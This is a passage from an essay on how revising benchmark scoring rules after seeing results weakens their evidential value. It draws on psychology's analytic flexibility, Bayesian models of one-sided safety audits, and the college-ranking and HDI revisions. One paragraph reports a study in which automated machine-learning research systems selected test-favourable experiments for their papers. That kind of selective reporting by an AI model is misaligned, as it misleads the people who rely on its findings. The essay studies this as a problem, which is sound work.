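If the four freedoms had acted as separate chances of error, together they would have produced false positives about 36% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the choices can be combined. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four comparisons make 72 possible analyses of one experiment. Even under a stricter 1% standard, a researcher with all four freedoms gets a false positive 21.5% of the time.

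### A search that nobody notices

Few researchers run 72 analyses and publish the best one, but *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that a single test can mislead in the same way. The researcher may have chosen that test because of the data, and with different data would have chosen another that seemed just as natural. Such a researcher can truthfully deny having searched for a result. But a p-value describes how often a procedure would give a false alarm over many possible datasets, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

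One of their examples is a study that claimed that, among richer men, those with bigger upper arms were more opposed to redistributing wealth. The pattern was not significant among American students when the researchers used a questionnaire from the Danish part of the study. The researchers noticed that two of the questions correlated poorly with the others in the American sample, perhaps because they described European-style market intervention that Americans found unfamiliar. After the researchers removed those two questions, the pattern became significant.

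Removing the bad questions was sensible and may have improved the questionnaire. But the researchers might not have looked for bad questions if the first result had been significant. Similarly, evaluators who drop two odd items from a benchmark after an implausible ranking might not have looked for them if the ranking had been plausible.

Gelman and Loken also cite a point made by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys and colleagues. A researcher with several reasonable measures may argue, perhaps correctly, that the one showing an effect is probably the least noisy, but it is a mistake to then draw conclusions from that measure alone. It is likewise a mistake to draw conclusions only from a scoring rule chosen because it agrees with experts, even if it is the best one available.

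Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named a related practice, "hypothesizing after the results are known", in which researchers present a hypothesis suggested by their data as if they had formed it beforehand. A benchmark's designers would do the equivalent if their release notes presented a new definition of safety as the one they had always used. Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the twelve harms Kerr attributed to the practice. A good reason for a scoring rule is no worse for being found after the results, but the false history leaves readers unaware that a different ranking might have led to a different rule.

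### The noise-blast test

The best-documented case of flexibility in a measure itself is a laboratory test of aggression called the Competitive Reaction Time Task. Participants are told they are playing a game of quick reactions against a stranger, but usually there is no stranger and a computer decides who wins. The loser of each round hears a blast of unpleasant noise, and participants choose how loud or how long their opponent's blasts will be. Researchers take louder and longer blasts as a sign of aggression.

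After 25 rounds, a researcher may have 25 volumes and 25 durations for each person to turn into a score. One team used only the first round, because in later rounds people's settings converged on their opponent's. Others averaged all the rounds, or multiplied volume by duration, sometimes after taking the logarithm or square root of duration. Some counted how often people chose a volume of 8 or more out of 10. Researchers had reasons for many of these choices, but at least one team gave its reason after seeing the result. It found no effect on duration, left duration out, and explained that participants had ignored that setting.

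Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, applied 13 scoring methods to data from three of their own experiments. In one of these, 84 people had played either a gory version of a shooting game or a version with a toy gun that fired tennis balls. These are seven of the 13 comparisons between the two groups:

| Aggression score | p-value |
|---|---|
| Number of high volume settings | below 0.001 |
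| Mean volume after losing a round | 0.045 |
| Mean volume | 0.074 |
| Mean of volume × duration | 0.099 |
| Mean duration | 0.334 |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 |
| Duration in the first round | 0.959 |

Only the first two of the 13 scores showed a significant increase in aggression after the violent game. Elson and colleagues also counted the very low volume settings and found that players of the violent game had chosen those more often as well. A researcher could therefore have used data from the same 84 people to argue that violent games make players more aggressive, less aggressive or neither. The players seem to have avoided the middle of the scale, a pattern that an average does not show.

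People who chose high volumes on average also tended to choose long durations, with a correlation of 0.76, but the result for mean volume was close to significant and the result for mean duration was not. A high correlation between a benchmark's old and new scoring rules is therefore weak evidence that they support the same conclusion.

In another experiment, 76 people had won or lost a football video game. Only six of the scoring methods suited this version of the task, and one of them, the duration chosen in the first round, gave a significant result. The original study had used that score. Earlier researchers had given a sound reason for using the first round, which is that retaliation hasn't yet set in, but an outsider can't tell whether the score was chosen for that reason or for its result. Some of the same researchers had used volume multiplied by duration for the violent-game experiment,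 where it showed no significant effect, so they didn't always end up with the most favorable score.

The largest experiment, with 214 people, gave no significant result under any of the 13 methods. Elson and colleagues suspect that the test is most likely to produce false positives in the small and medium-sized samples that psychologists commonly use.

Elson later counted 157 scoring methods in 130 publications, according to *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021). Some differed only trivially, for example by averaging 30 rounds instead of 25. But most appeared in only one publication, and researchers rarely explained their choice.

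Warburton and Bushman (2019), in *The competitive reaction time task*, defend the test's flexibility because it lets researchers study a wide range of questions. This defence is fair when the question determines the score, as when someone studying unprovoked aggression looks only at the first round. The choice of score also matters less for some questions than for others. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) found that the test's relations with personality traits varied only slightly with the scoring method.

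Lobbestael and colleagues tried to choose a score without asking which one produced the expected effects. They pooled data from 423 people and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of responses that tend to rise and fall together. The analysis separated the settings people chose before they first heard a noise blast from those they chose afterwards. The researchers then compared the two scores with questionnaires on aggression and narcissism. Evaluators revising a benchmark could similarly study how responses group together, then check the new score against evidence other than the disputed ranking.

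Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, see the noise-blast test's problems as common in psychology. They define questionable measurement practices as decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a measure, whether through ignorance, negligence, misrepresentation or a failure to say what was done. A summary of their article by the Association for Psychological Science gives the example of depression research, where even a large study with methods fixed in advance might not measure depression adequately. Likewise, a benchmark's scoring rule may be bad even if it was written before the results and so could not have been chosen to suit them.

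### Reporting every defensible choice

Analysts can disagree widely even without a stake in the answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the differences.

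A single team can explore this variety with a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. The researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every combination and report all the results. The three rules for failed attempts make a small multiverse, in which only the weak model's score changes. Someone who sees all the scores will know that the dispute is about that model and depends on what a failed attempt means.

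A multiverse analysis can't show which scoring rule is right, and its results shouldn't be counted as votes. Nine of the 13 aggression scores are averages of largely the same settings, so a majority count would miss an effect that appears only in extreme settings, even if it were real. Someone also has to decide which rules are defensible. If a benchmark is meant to measure willingness to do harm, counting failed attempts as safe contradicts its definition, and including that rule for completeness would make the results look more uncertain than they are.

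### Stopping when the answer looks right

Physicists usually agree on what they are measuring, but they, too, often know what answer to expect. In a 1974 speech at Caltech, Richard Feynman described what happened after Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with oil drops. Millikan's value was slightly too low because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later values rose gradually. Experimenters who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, and those who got a number close to his didn't look so hard.

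The history only partly fits this story. In 1917 Millikan gave the electron's charge as 4.774, in the units of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.005. The modern value is 4.803. Physicists broadly accepted his figure for about a decade, but the change in published values after that was more sudden than gradual. From the late 1920s, a method using X-rays, which didn't depend on Millikan's assumption about the viscosity of air, exposed the error by giving results of around 4.79 to 4.80. Physicists traced the conflict to that assumption in the 1930s.

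*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) gives broader evidence that physicists trusted their results too much. It compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, better ones and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. For example, a 1941 review put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, which is about 16 below the modern value. Physicists would produce this pattern if they stopped looking for errors once a result agreed with earlier ones, but they could also produce it by sharing an error that none of them had thought of.

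Correcting real grading errors can make a score less accurate if the evaluator stops looking once the result seems plausible. Suppose one grading error raises a model's score by five points and another lowers it by five, so the score is right. An evaluator who thinks the score is too high searches the transcripts, fixes the first error, and stops because the ranking now looks plausible. The new score is five points too low, yet the evaluator can justify the change by documenting a real error.

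### The choices open to AI evaluators

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust after seeing how AI agents behave in an experiment:

| Part of the experiment | Choices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the agent | 5 | Model version, randomness settings, limits on tokens and turns |
| Its software and surroundings | 5 | Tools, memory, placement of instructions |
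| Prompts | 5 | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Experimental design | 3 | Tasks, items, number of runs |
| Processing responses | 4 | Reading answers, handling refusals, retrying failures |
| Analysis | 6 | Outcome, method of averaging, exclusions |
| Reporting | 3 | Which models and pilot runs to mention |

The paper focuses mainly on behavioural experiments, such as economic games played by language models. It describes ordinary benchmarks as less exposed because their test sets and metrics are fixed, but a post hoc revision reopens the choices about items, response processing and analysis. If only the scoring changes, evaluators can try dozens of rules on saved transcripts with little extra work. They have similar freedom when choosing how to fit a curve to the results, as in estimates of the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete.

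Vaccaro demonstrated this problem using anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.0 on an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Some of this spread is probably real, because models may well differ in how susceptible they are, but a researcher who reported only a few versions could still support almost any general claim about language models.

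Readers of a finished paper will have trouble detecting such selection. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems that automate machine-learning research. Both tended to select experiments for the final paper that had scored well on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. An automated auditor given only the papers classified them as flawed or sound with 51% accuracy, barely better than chance. When it was also given the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

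The psychologists' numbers don't apply directly to benchmarks. The simulations by Simmons and colleagues contained no real effect, whereas AI models really differ, and evaluators can rerun them on many items to reduce random noise. Most benchmark papers also report no significance test, so there is no 5% error rate to inflate. Evaluators instead tend to stop when the ranking looks plausible, which can be a much easier standard to meet. A rule unrelated to the construct would satisfy experts half the time if they object only that one model should rank above another, but only once in 120 attempts if they specify the order of five models in advance.

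A psychologist's choice of score may affect a single paper, while people can use a benchmark's scoring rule to rank new models for years, so a bad revision to the rule does more damage. But those later models provide a test that the psychologist often lacks, because nobody could have chosen the rule to suit results that didn't exist yet.

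## How much evidence a revised score still carries

A result can still be informative after evaluators have seen it and changed it. How informative it is depends on whether they would have made the same change if the original result had been right. A small probability model with invented numbers illustrates this precisely.

### Overturning alarms whatever the truth

Suppose experts think a new AI model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and the test sorts them like this:

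| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Clear | 40 | 640 | 5.9% |

A clear result therefore lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 5.9%. The likelihood ratio measures how strong a result is as evidence. It is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. The ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for a clear result and 4 for an alarm. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a clear result turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 16. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

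Now suppose the experts find the alarms implausible and review them, while nobody reviews the clear results. This is a one-sided audit, a search for errors only among results that point in one direction. The reviewers overturn each alarm with probability *r*, whether or not the model is dangerous. The likelihood ratio of a final clear result becomes

(0.2 + 0.8*r*) / (0.8 + 0.2*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the reviewers clear another 80 dangerous models and 80 safe ones. Of the 840 models with a final clear result, 120 are dangerous, or 14.3%. If *r* is 1, every model gets a clear result, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 20%, the same as the experts believed before the test.

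A reader who knows the test's error rates but doesn't know about the review will still calculate 5.9%. The gap between 5.9% and the true figure measures how far the experts have presented their prior belief as a test result.

The review makes only the clear results less informative. A model whose alarm survives the review still has a 50% chance of being dangerous, because the reviewers removed the same proportion of true and false alarms. Publishing the original results would also restore the lost information, because readers could then separate the 680 models that were clear from the start, 5.9% of which are dangerous, from the 160 whose alarms the reviewers overturned, half of which are dangerous.

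### Why more testing may not help

Running more tests can make the error larger. Suppose evaluators run ten independent tests on a model that is in fact dangerous, and reviewers overturn half of the alarms. On average, the tests raise eight alarms and the published record shows four, along with six clear results. A reader who treats these as unreviewed results will put the chance of danger at about 1.5%. The chance is about 85% for a reader who knows how the review worked, because each remaining alarm still multiplies the odds of danger by 4, while each clear result reduces them by only a third.

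*First Impressions Matter*, an economics paper by Rabin and Schrag (1999), studies a similar process within one person's mind. The person reads evidence correctly when it supports what he already believes, but misreads contrary evidence as supportive with probability *q*. The paper shows that an observer who knows about this bias may reasonably favour the opposite belief, and that even unlimited evidence can leave the person almost certain of something false. If the evidence is as accurate as the test above, their formula implies that someone who wrongly believes a model is safe will, on average, read more evidence as reassuring than as worrying once *q* exceeds 37.5%.

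### A review that finds real faults

Reviewers sometimes have good reason to overturn an alarm, such as a crash in the test software or a "harmful" task that was actually harmless. Suppose they overturn 80% of false alarms but only 10% of true ones. The table compares this review with the random one, and with an equally good review that also covers all-clear results, reversing 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

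| Review | Chance of danger after a final alarm | After a final clear result | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.9% | 40 | 160 |
| Half of alarms overturned at random | 50% | 14.3% | 120 | 80 |
| Faults found among alarms only | 82% | 6.8% | 56 | 32 |
| Faults found among alarms and clear results | 65% | 3.3% | 24 | 96 |

Even the one-sided review improves the test when it finds real faults. It reduces the number of misclassified models from 200 to 88 and makes an alarm much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous. But a pass becomes slightly weaker evidence that a model is safe, because 16 dangerous models now pass in addition to the 40 that the test originally missed.

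Reviewing clear results as well as alarms makes a clear result much safer to rely on. It catches 32 more dangerous models than reviewing alarms alone, but it also wrongly flags 64 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if clearing a dangerous model is more than twice as bad as flagging a safe one, as it usually would be if "dangerous" means capable of contributing to a catastrophe.

Suppose reviewers overturn a share *t* of true alarms and a share *f* of false alarms. Overturning an alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by *t*/*f*, and upholding it multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). If *t* and *f* are equal, both ratios are 1 and the review adds no information, regardless of the reviewers' effort or sincerity. If *f* is larger than *t*, the review works as intended, because overturning an alarm lowers the odds of danger and upholding it raises them.

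A review must be much better to justify treating an overturned alarm exactly like an original clear result. In this model, *t* would have to be no more than a sixteenth of *f*, so reviewers who overturn 80% of false alarms could overturn no more than 5% of true ones. The reviewers in the table overturn 10% of true alarms, so an overturned alarm still leaves an 11% chance of danger, compared with 5.9% for a model whose original result was clear.

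Keeping the test result and the review separate is more informative in the two-sided case too. The final labels give readers two figures, 65% and 3.3%, but the full record gives four:

| Original result | Reviewers' decision | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Upheld | 82% |
| Clear | Overturned | 33% |
| Alarm | Overturned | 11% |
| Clear | Upheld | 1.4% |

This assumes that someone knows *t* and *f*. Evaluators could estimate them by giving reviewers a mixture of alarms, some from deliberately dangerous models and others caused by breaking the test, without saying which were which. They would need to do the same separately for clear results. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, explain why for cancer screening. When doctors give a second test only to patients with a particular result on the first, the second test's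 measured accuracy applies to those patients and may differ from its accuracy in general. Similarly, a dangerous model that passes the original test may be unusually good at hiding the problem, so reviewers who are good at recognising false alarms may be poor at finding missed dangers.

Some medical researchers use the same one-sided review when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. They retest only the samples on which the two tests disagree, then use the retest to correct the results, a practice called discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. Suppose the tests agree on 90 samples out of 100. Even if the researchers settled the other ten by tossing a coin, about five would go in the new test's favor, and its reported accuracy would rise from 90% to about 95%. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies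 Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) has an appendix on the problems with this practice. A later review of methods, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, notes that researchers typically advise against it because its estimates are biased.

### Choosing weights to produce a ranking

Experts can also make a measure reflect their opinion without overturning any result. Suppose three models each have two scores, and evaluators combine the scores in a weighted average whose weights add up to 1.

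| Weight on the first score | Model A (0.9, 0.2) | Model B (0.7, 0.7) | Model C (0.3, 0.9) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.36 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.84 | C |

Whichever model the experts think is best, some weight puts it first. Evaluators could defend any of these weights by arguing that one property matters more or that both matter equally. If they chose the weight to match the experts' favourite, the match was certain in advance, whether or not the average measures anything useful. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence for the formula. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober write that "accommodation is easy" in a passage quoted in Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation*.

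The philosopher John Worrall argues that evidence used to build a specific version of a theory supports that version over its rivals, but only for people who already accept the general theory. His example is the creationist who explains fossils by supposing that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them. The fossils are a good reason to prefer this version of creationism to others, but no reason to believe creationism. Likewise, the experts' preference for model A gives no reason to think that a weighted average of these two scores is the right measure. It supports a weight of 0.9 over 0.5 only if we already accept that measure.

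Worrall contrasts this with the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory and added an unknown planet to account for the difference. They fitted this planet to the data as deliberately as the creationist did, but the revised theory also predicted that observers would find a new planet, which they did.

The equivalent for a benchmark is a held-out case, which is a model, item or judgement that evaluators leave out of the revision and later use to test it. Suppose they fix the weight at 0.9 and then evaluate a new model, D, which scores 0.8 and 0.4. Its weighted average is 0.76, which ranks it second, between A and B. Before showing the experts this result, the evaluators ask them to place D among the other three models. There are four possible places, so agreement is no longer guaranteed. If a formula that captured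 what the experts cared about would match their placement three times in four, and an arbitrary formula would match it one time in four, a match would be three times as likely under the first formula.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give a mathematical example of the difference. Two rival formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, both fit the same three data points perfectly. For a fourth point, one formula predicts 10 and the other about 11.1. The observed value is 10, so the fourth point distinguishes between the formulas, which the first three could not do.

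If few models are available, evaluators can use cross-validation, which means leaving out each model in turn, fitting the weights to the rest, and checking the prediction for the one left out. In another of Steele and Werndl's examples, a formula with an extra variable fits the whole dataset better than a simpler formula but predicts the left-out points less well. Likewise, a benchmark index with more weights can match the experts' known rankings more closely but place new models less accurately.

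If evaluators change the weight because the formula misplaced the held-out model D, they have used D to build the formula and need another model to test it. Even if the revised formula agrees with new judgements from the same experts, those experts may be wrong about danger.

### When fitted evidence still counts

Evidence used to build a measure can sometimes also support it. Steele and Werndl show that under Bayes' rule, the same data can both set a theory's adjustable numbers and raise the probability of the theory as a whole. This can happen when the theory could not have fitted every possible set of data equally well.

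In the weighting example with three models, changing the weight can produce four of the six possible orders, but no weight puts B last. If the experts had put B last, their ranking would have refuted the formula. With ten models and still only two scores, changing the weight can produce at most 46 of more than 3.6 million possible orders, because each of the 45 pairs of models can swap places only once as the weight rises. Matching the experts' whole ranking of ten models would therefore be quite impressive, even if the evaluators had searched for a weight that did so. It would be less impressive if both scores and the experts' opinions mostly followed general capability, since many weights would then give similar rankings. Evaluators who can also choose which benchmarks to include, and give each its own weight, can produce far more orders, so a match is weaker evidence.

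The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, proposes a general standard for such cases, which she calls severity. Data are good evidence for a claim only if they fit it and would be very unlikely to fit it so well if it were false. By this standard, the procedure must have been likely to expose an error, and whether the data or the claim came first doesn't matter in itself.

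The example that convinced her involved her own car. Someone had dented it, and she searched near the site of the accident for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. The police then had the owner of a matching car back into hers. The tail fin fit the dent perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Although she had picked this suspect because his car matched, the match was still strong evidence, since the wrong car would almost certainly not have fit so well.

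The same standard separates good and bad ways of explaining away an unwelcome result. Immanuel Velikovsky believed that ancient peoples had lived through cosmic catastrophes. When a culture kept records but didn't mention these events, he said it had suffered collective amnesia. He could say this of any culture whose records left them out, whether or not its people had forgotten anything. In the probability model, this corresponds to overturning every alarm.

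In 1919, by contrast, British astronomers rejected some photographs of a solar eclipse that seemed to contradict Einstein's general theory of relativity, because they concluded that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror in the telescope. Mayo argues that they were justified, because they could detect the distortion from the measurements without assuming that Einstein was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes that another philosopher, Hudson, has questioned whether the historical evidence against the photographs was so clear.

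Mayo (2025) also applies severity to the replication crisis, since a hypothesis has not passed a severe test if researchers' flexibility made a good fit easy to get. Evaluators who revise a benchmark can likewise ask how likely their procedure would have been to reveal a problem if the new scoring rule were wrong.

Severity ignores how common danger was to begin with, which matters for safety reviews. Reviewers who overturn only 10% of true alarms seem reliable. But if 90% of models were dangerous instead of 20%, about 82% of the alarms they overturned would be true. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) criticise Mayo's account on other grounds, including its neglect of research context, and argue that Bayesian statistics can account for severe testing too.

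### When the experts should outweigh the test

A Bayesian can also defend experts who refuse to believe an alarm. Suppose they have excellent reasons to think a particular model has only a 1% chance of being dangerous. After an alarm from the test above, they should raise this to about 3.9%. They are right to go on thinking the model is probably safe, because one poor test shouldn't override everything else they know.

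This is a good argument about what the experts should believe, but it doesn't justify recording the result as clear. A reader who shares their 1% prior and sees a clear result will lower it to about 0.25%, when the alarm should have raised it to 3.9%. This counts the prior twice, once when the experts reinterpret the alarm and again when the reader updates on the revised result.

Rabin and Schrag illustrate this distinction with a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher can reasonably let his existing opinion of the student influence the mark, but he would be wrong to treat that mark as further evidence of the student's ability.

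Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call this mistake double updating and show how quickly it can make people's beliefs diverge. In their example, two people see the same seven signals about whether A or B is true. Three point to A, one points to B, and three are ambiguous. One person starts with a 75% belief in A and the other with 25%. If they ignored the ambiguous signals, they would end at 92% and 57%, so both would think A more likely. If each read every ambiguous signal as support for whichever answer they currently thought more likely, and remembered it that way, they would end at 99% and 14%.

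Fryer and colleagues then gave summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty to more than 600 people online. People's prior beliefs affected which side they thought the summaries supported. On at least one of the two topics, more than half the participants moved further from the average opinion after reading them. This might be reasonable for people with relevant knowledge that the experimenters didn't ask about, so the experiment doesn't prove that they were all irrational. But it is another reason to hide the models' names from expert reviewers.

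The experts should therefore report their prior and the test result separately. They could write that the test raised an alarm, which multiplies the odds of danger by 4, and that they have raised their estimate of the chance of danger from 1% to 4%. A regulator who started at 20% could then calculate 50% from the same alarm and ask the experts why they started so low. The report should also include any staff survey, such as Anthropic has used to judge a model's abilities, and label it as opinion.

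Asking about the prior matters because Bayes' rule allows unreasonable ones. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, objects that a creationist who started with an extreme enough belief could update correctly on all the evidence for evolution and remain almost certain of creationism. A developer that initially put the chance of danger at one in a million would need about ten independent alarms in a row before it considered danger as likely as safety. If it published only its conclusion, outsiders might think its confidence came from the tests when it came almost entirely from the prior.

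Some medical researchers already report retests of disputed results separately from the original agreement figures. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026), an independent laboratory retested every sample on which a new test and an established one disagreed, without knowing the original results. The researchers described the retest findings but left the main agreement figures unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) did the same with a test for infected joints, so readers can see both how often it disagreed with the comparison method and what further tests found when it did.

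## What revisions of older public indices show

Publishers who rank universities or countries rarely have a better test to turn to, as medical researchers usually do when they retest disputed samples. The publishers have changed their formulas in public for decades, and critics have followed several of these changes closely enough to compare the official reasons with the effects.

### Caltech and the U.S. News rankings

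U.S. News & World Report began ranking American colleges in 1983 by asking university presidents which were best. A few years later an editor, Mel Elfin, set out to replace the survey with a formula. According to Nicholas Thompson's *Playing with Numbers* (Washington Monthly, 2000), the first formula gave the top spot to a college whose name Elfin could no longer remember when Thompson interviewed him. Elfin thought this as absurd as naming a weak hitter baseball's most valuable player, and he replaced the statistician. The new statistician, Robert Morse, wrote a formula that put Yale first, and Elfin accepted it.

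Harvard, Yale or Princeton then ranked first every year until 1999. *Cooking the School Books* (Gottlieb, 1999) quotes Elfin calling the result "both a justification and a discovery that we're on the right track". But he had already rejected a formula because it didn't put familiar names on top, so seeing them there was no evidence for the formula he kept. Reviewers the magazine hired in 1997 concluded that its weights "lack any defensible empirical or theoretical basis".

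The score included spending per student, but until 1999 the magazine counted only each national university's rank in spending. That year it began to count the amounts, and Caltech jumped from ninth to first. In *U.S. News Responds to the NORC Report*, the magazine attributes the change to advice from a RAND study of its law school rankings. A year later it took the logarithm of spending and gave less credit for research at universities with many graduate students. Princeton then ranked first and Caltech fourth.

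Spending figures from the 1997 edition, when Caltech spent $74,000 per student, Yale $45,000 and Harvard $43,000, illustrate the three rules:

| How spending counts | Caltech's lead over Yale | Yale's lead over Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Order only (before 1999) | 3 places | 3 places |
| Amount (1999) | $29,000 | $2,000 |
| Natural logarithm of the amount (2000) | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The original rule treated a gap of $29,000 and a gap of $2,000 as equal, which is hard to defend. The logarithm counts the first gap as much larger than the second, but it gives Caltech's lead over Yale no more weight than the lead of a university spending $16,400 over one spending $10,000.

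Thompson (2000), in *Cooking the School Books (Yet Again)*, argued that the editors just wanted the famous names back. Before publication, he had warned that only substantial tinkering could move Caltech out of first place. Morse and another editor denied an earlier report that staff had discussed revising the surprising 1999 result. The magazine also had reasonable official reasons for the change. Gater (2002), in *A Review of Measures Used in U.S. News & World Report*, reports its explanation that, past a certain level, more spending doesn't buy proportionately more quality. According to Gottlieb, two years before Caltech came first, the magazine was already worried about giving too much credit for expensive research, so it didn't invent that concern to remove Caltech. Gater still rejects the discount for research, because undergraduates benefit from studying where research is done.

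Gottlieb points out that someone who builds a formula for baseball teams can check it against games won, but no list of the best universities exists to check a college formula against. Popularity with applicants isn't an independent check, because the rankings affect it. *Reaching for the Brass Ring* (Ehrenberg, 2002) describes a study of selective private colleges that Ehrenberg co-wrote. When a college rose five places, two figures used in the ranking changed: the share of applicants it admitted the next year fell by about two percentage points, and the share of admitted students who enrolled rose by almost one.

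The magazine advised readers not to track colleges' moves from year to year, since its methods might change. Clarke (2002) found in *Quantifying Quality* that formula changes made national university ranks incomparable between every pair of consecutive editions from 1995 to 2000. Even so, the ranks of the top fifty in 1995 correlated at 0.95 with their ranks in 2000. A formula change can leave most ranks alone and still alter first place, which gets the news coverage.

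### A new average for human development

The United Nations Development Programme, or UNDP, has published the Human Development Index since 1990 to show that development involves more than income. It rates each country's health, education and income from 0 to 1 and averages the three. In 2010 the UNDP changed the kind of average. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out both formulas, which in plain notation are:

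Old index = (health + education + income) / 3

New index = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The old formula is the arithmetic mean and the new one is the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. China's ratings come from the UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index*, and the second country is invented:

| Country | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
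|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2010 | 0.847 | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Uneven country | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.220 | 0.673 | 0.563 |

Critics had complained since at least 1991 that the old formula let a high score in one area fully make up for a low score in another. No particular country's rank prompted the change. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, who headed research at the UNDP's report office, gives the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic. A given improvement in health should matter more there than it did before the epidemic, but under the arithmetic mean it counts the same.

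Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, add a technical reason for using the geometric mean. Doubling every country's education rating would multiply all the final scores by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged, whereas with an arithmetic mean it would give education more weight. These are arguments from principle, and nobody tested the new formula against an outcome outside the index.

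The UNDP plotted countries' 2010 Human Development Index scores under the old and new methods, and it applied the new formula to the older indicators to trace past decades. Readers could see that the geometric mean lowered scores most for countries with uneven results across the index's dimensions and changed ranks only moderately.

Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, then worked out what the new formula implied about the value of life. Suppose a country's life expectancy falls by one year. How much must annual income per person rise to keep the index where it was? For small changes, the answer follows from the formula by calculus. If income is *Y* dollars and life expectancy is *L* years, it is

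*Y* × ln(*Y* / 163) / (*L* − 20)

The lowest values on the index's scales are an income of $163 and a life expectancy of 20 years. For China, with an income of $7,263 and a life expectancy of 73.5, an extra year of life is worth about $515 of income. With an arithmetic mean and the same scales, it would be worth about $747. As income approaches $163, the logarithm of income divided by $163 approaches zero, and so does the value of a year of life. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, put that value at $8,800 in Qatar and $0.51 in Zimbabwe.

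Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, or opportunities to lead the lives they choose, and puts no price on life. He said the huge gap between Qatar and Zimbabwe only reflects how little extra income adds to capabilities in a rich country. He also played down the complaint that the change made Africa look worse, since Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. Above all, he thought critics should judge the method by "the soundness of its principles" and not by whether they liked the results.

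Ravallion replied that substitution is about trade-offs, so people who changed the formula because of its trade-offs can't call them irrelevant afterwards. He agreed that the old formula was faulty, but argued that another family of indices, which the economist Satya Chakravarty developed, could have fixed the fault without such strange valuations.

Rodríguez's rule would have protected the college rankings from Elfin, but it is too strict if it excludes Ravallion's objection. The principle implies the 51-cent figure, which its supporters had not discussed in their reports. Giving up a rule because of what it implies is a normal part of reflective equilibrium, and is different from giving one up because Harvard came ninth.

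Intuition doesn't clearly favour either the Human Development Index (HDI) or Chakravarty's indices. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Experts who looked only at the ranking would have approved the HDI's formula, even though they might reject its trade-offs. Zambrano traced each problem to a particular assumption and showed how to build an index that avoids both problems. The UNDP still used the geometric mean for the HDI in its *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes*.

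### Chile's fall in Doing Business

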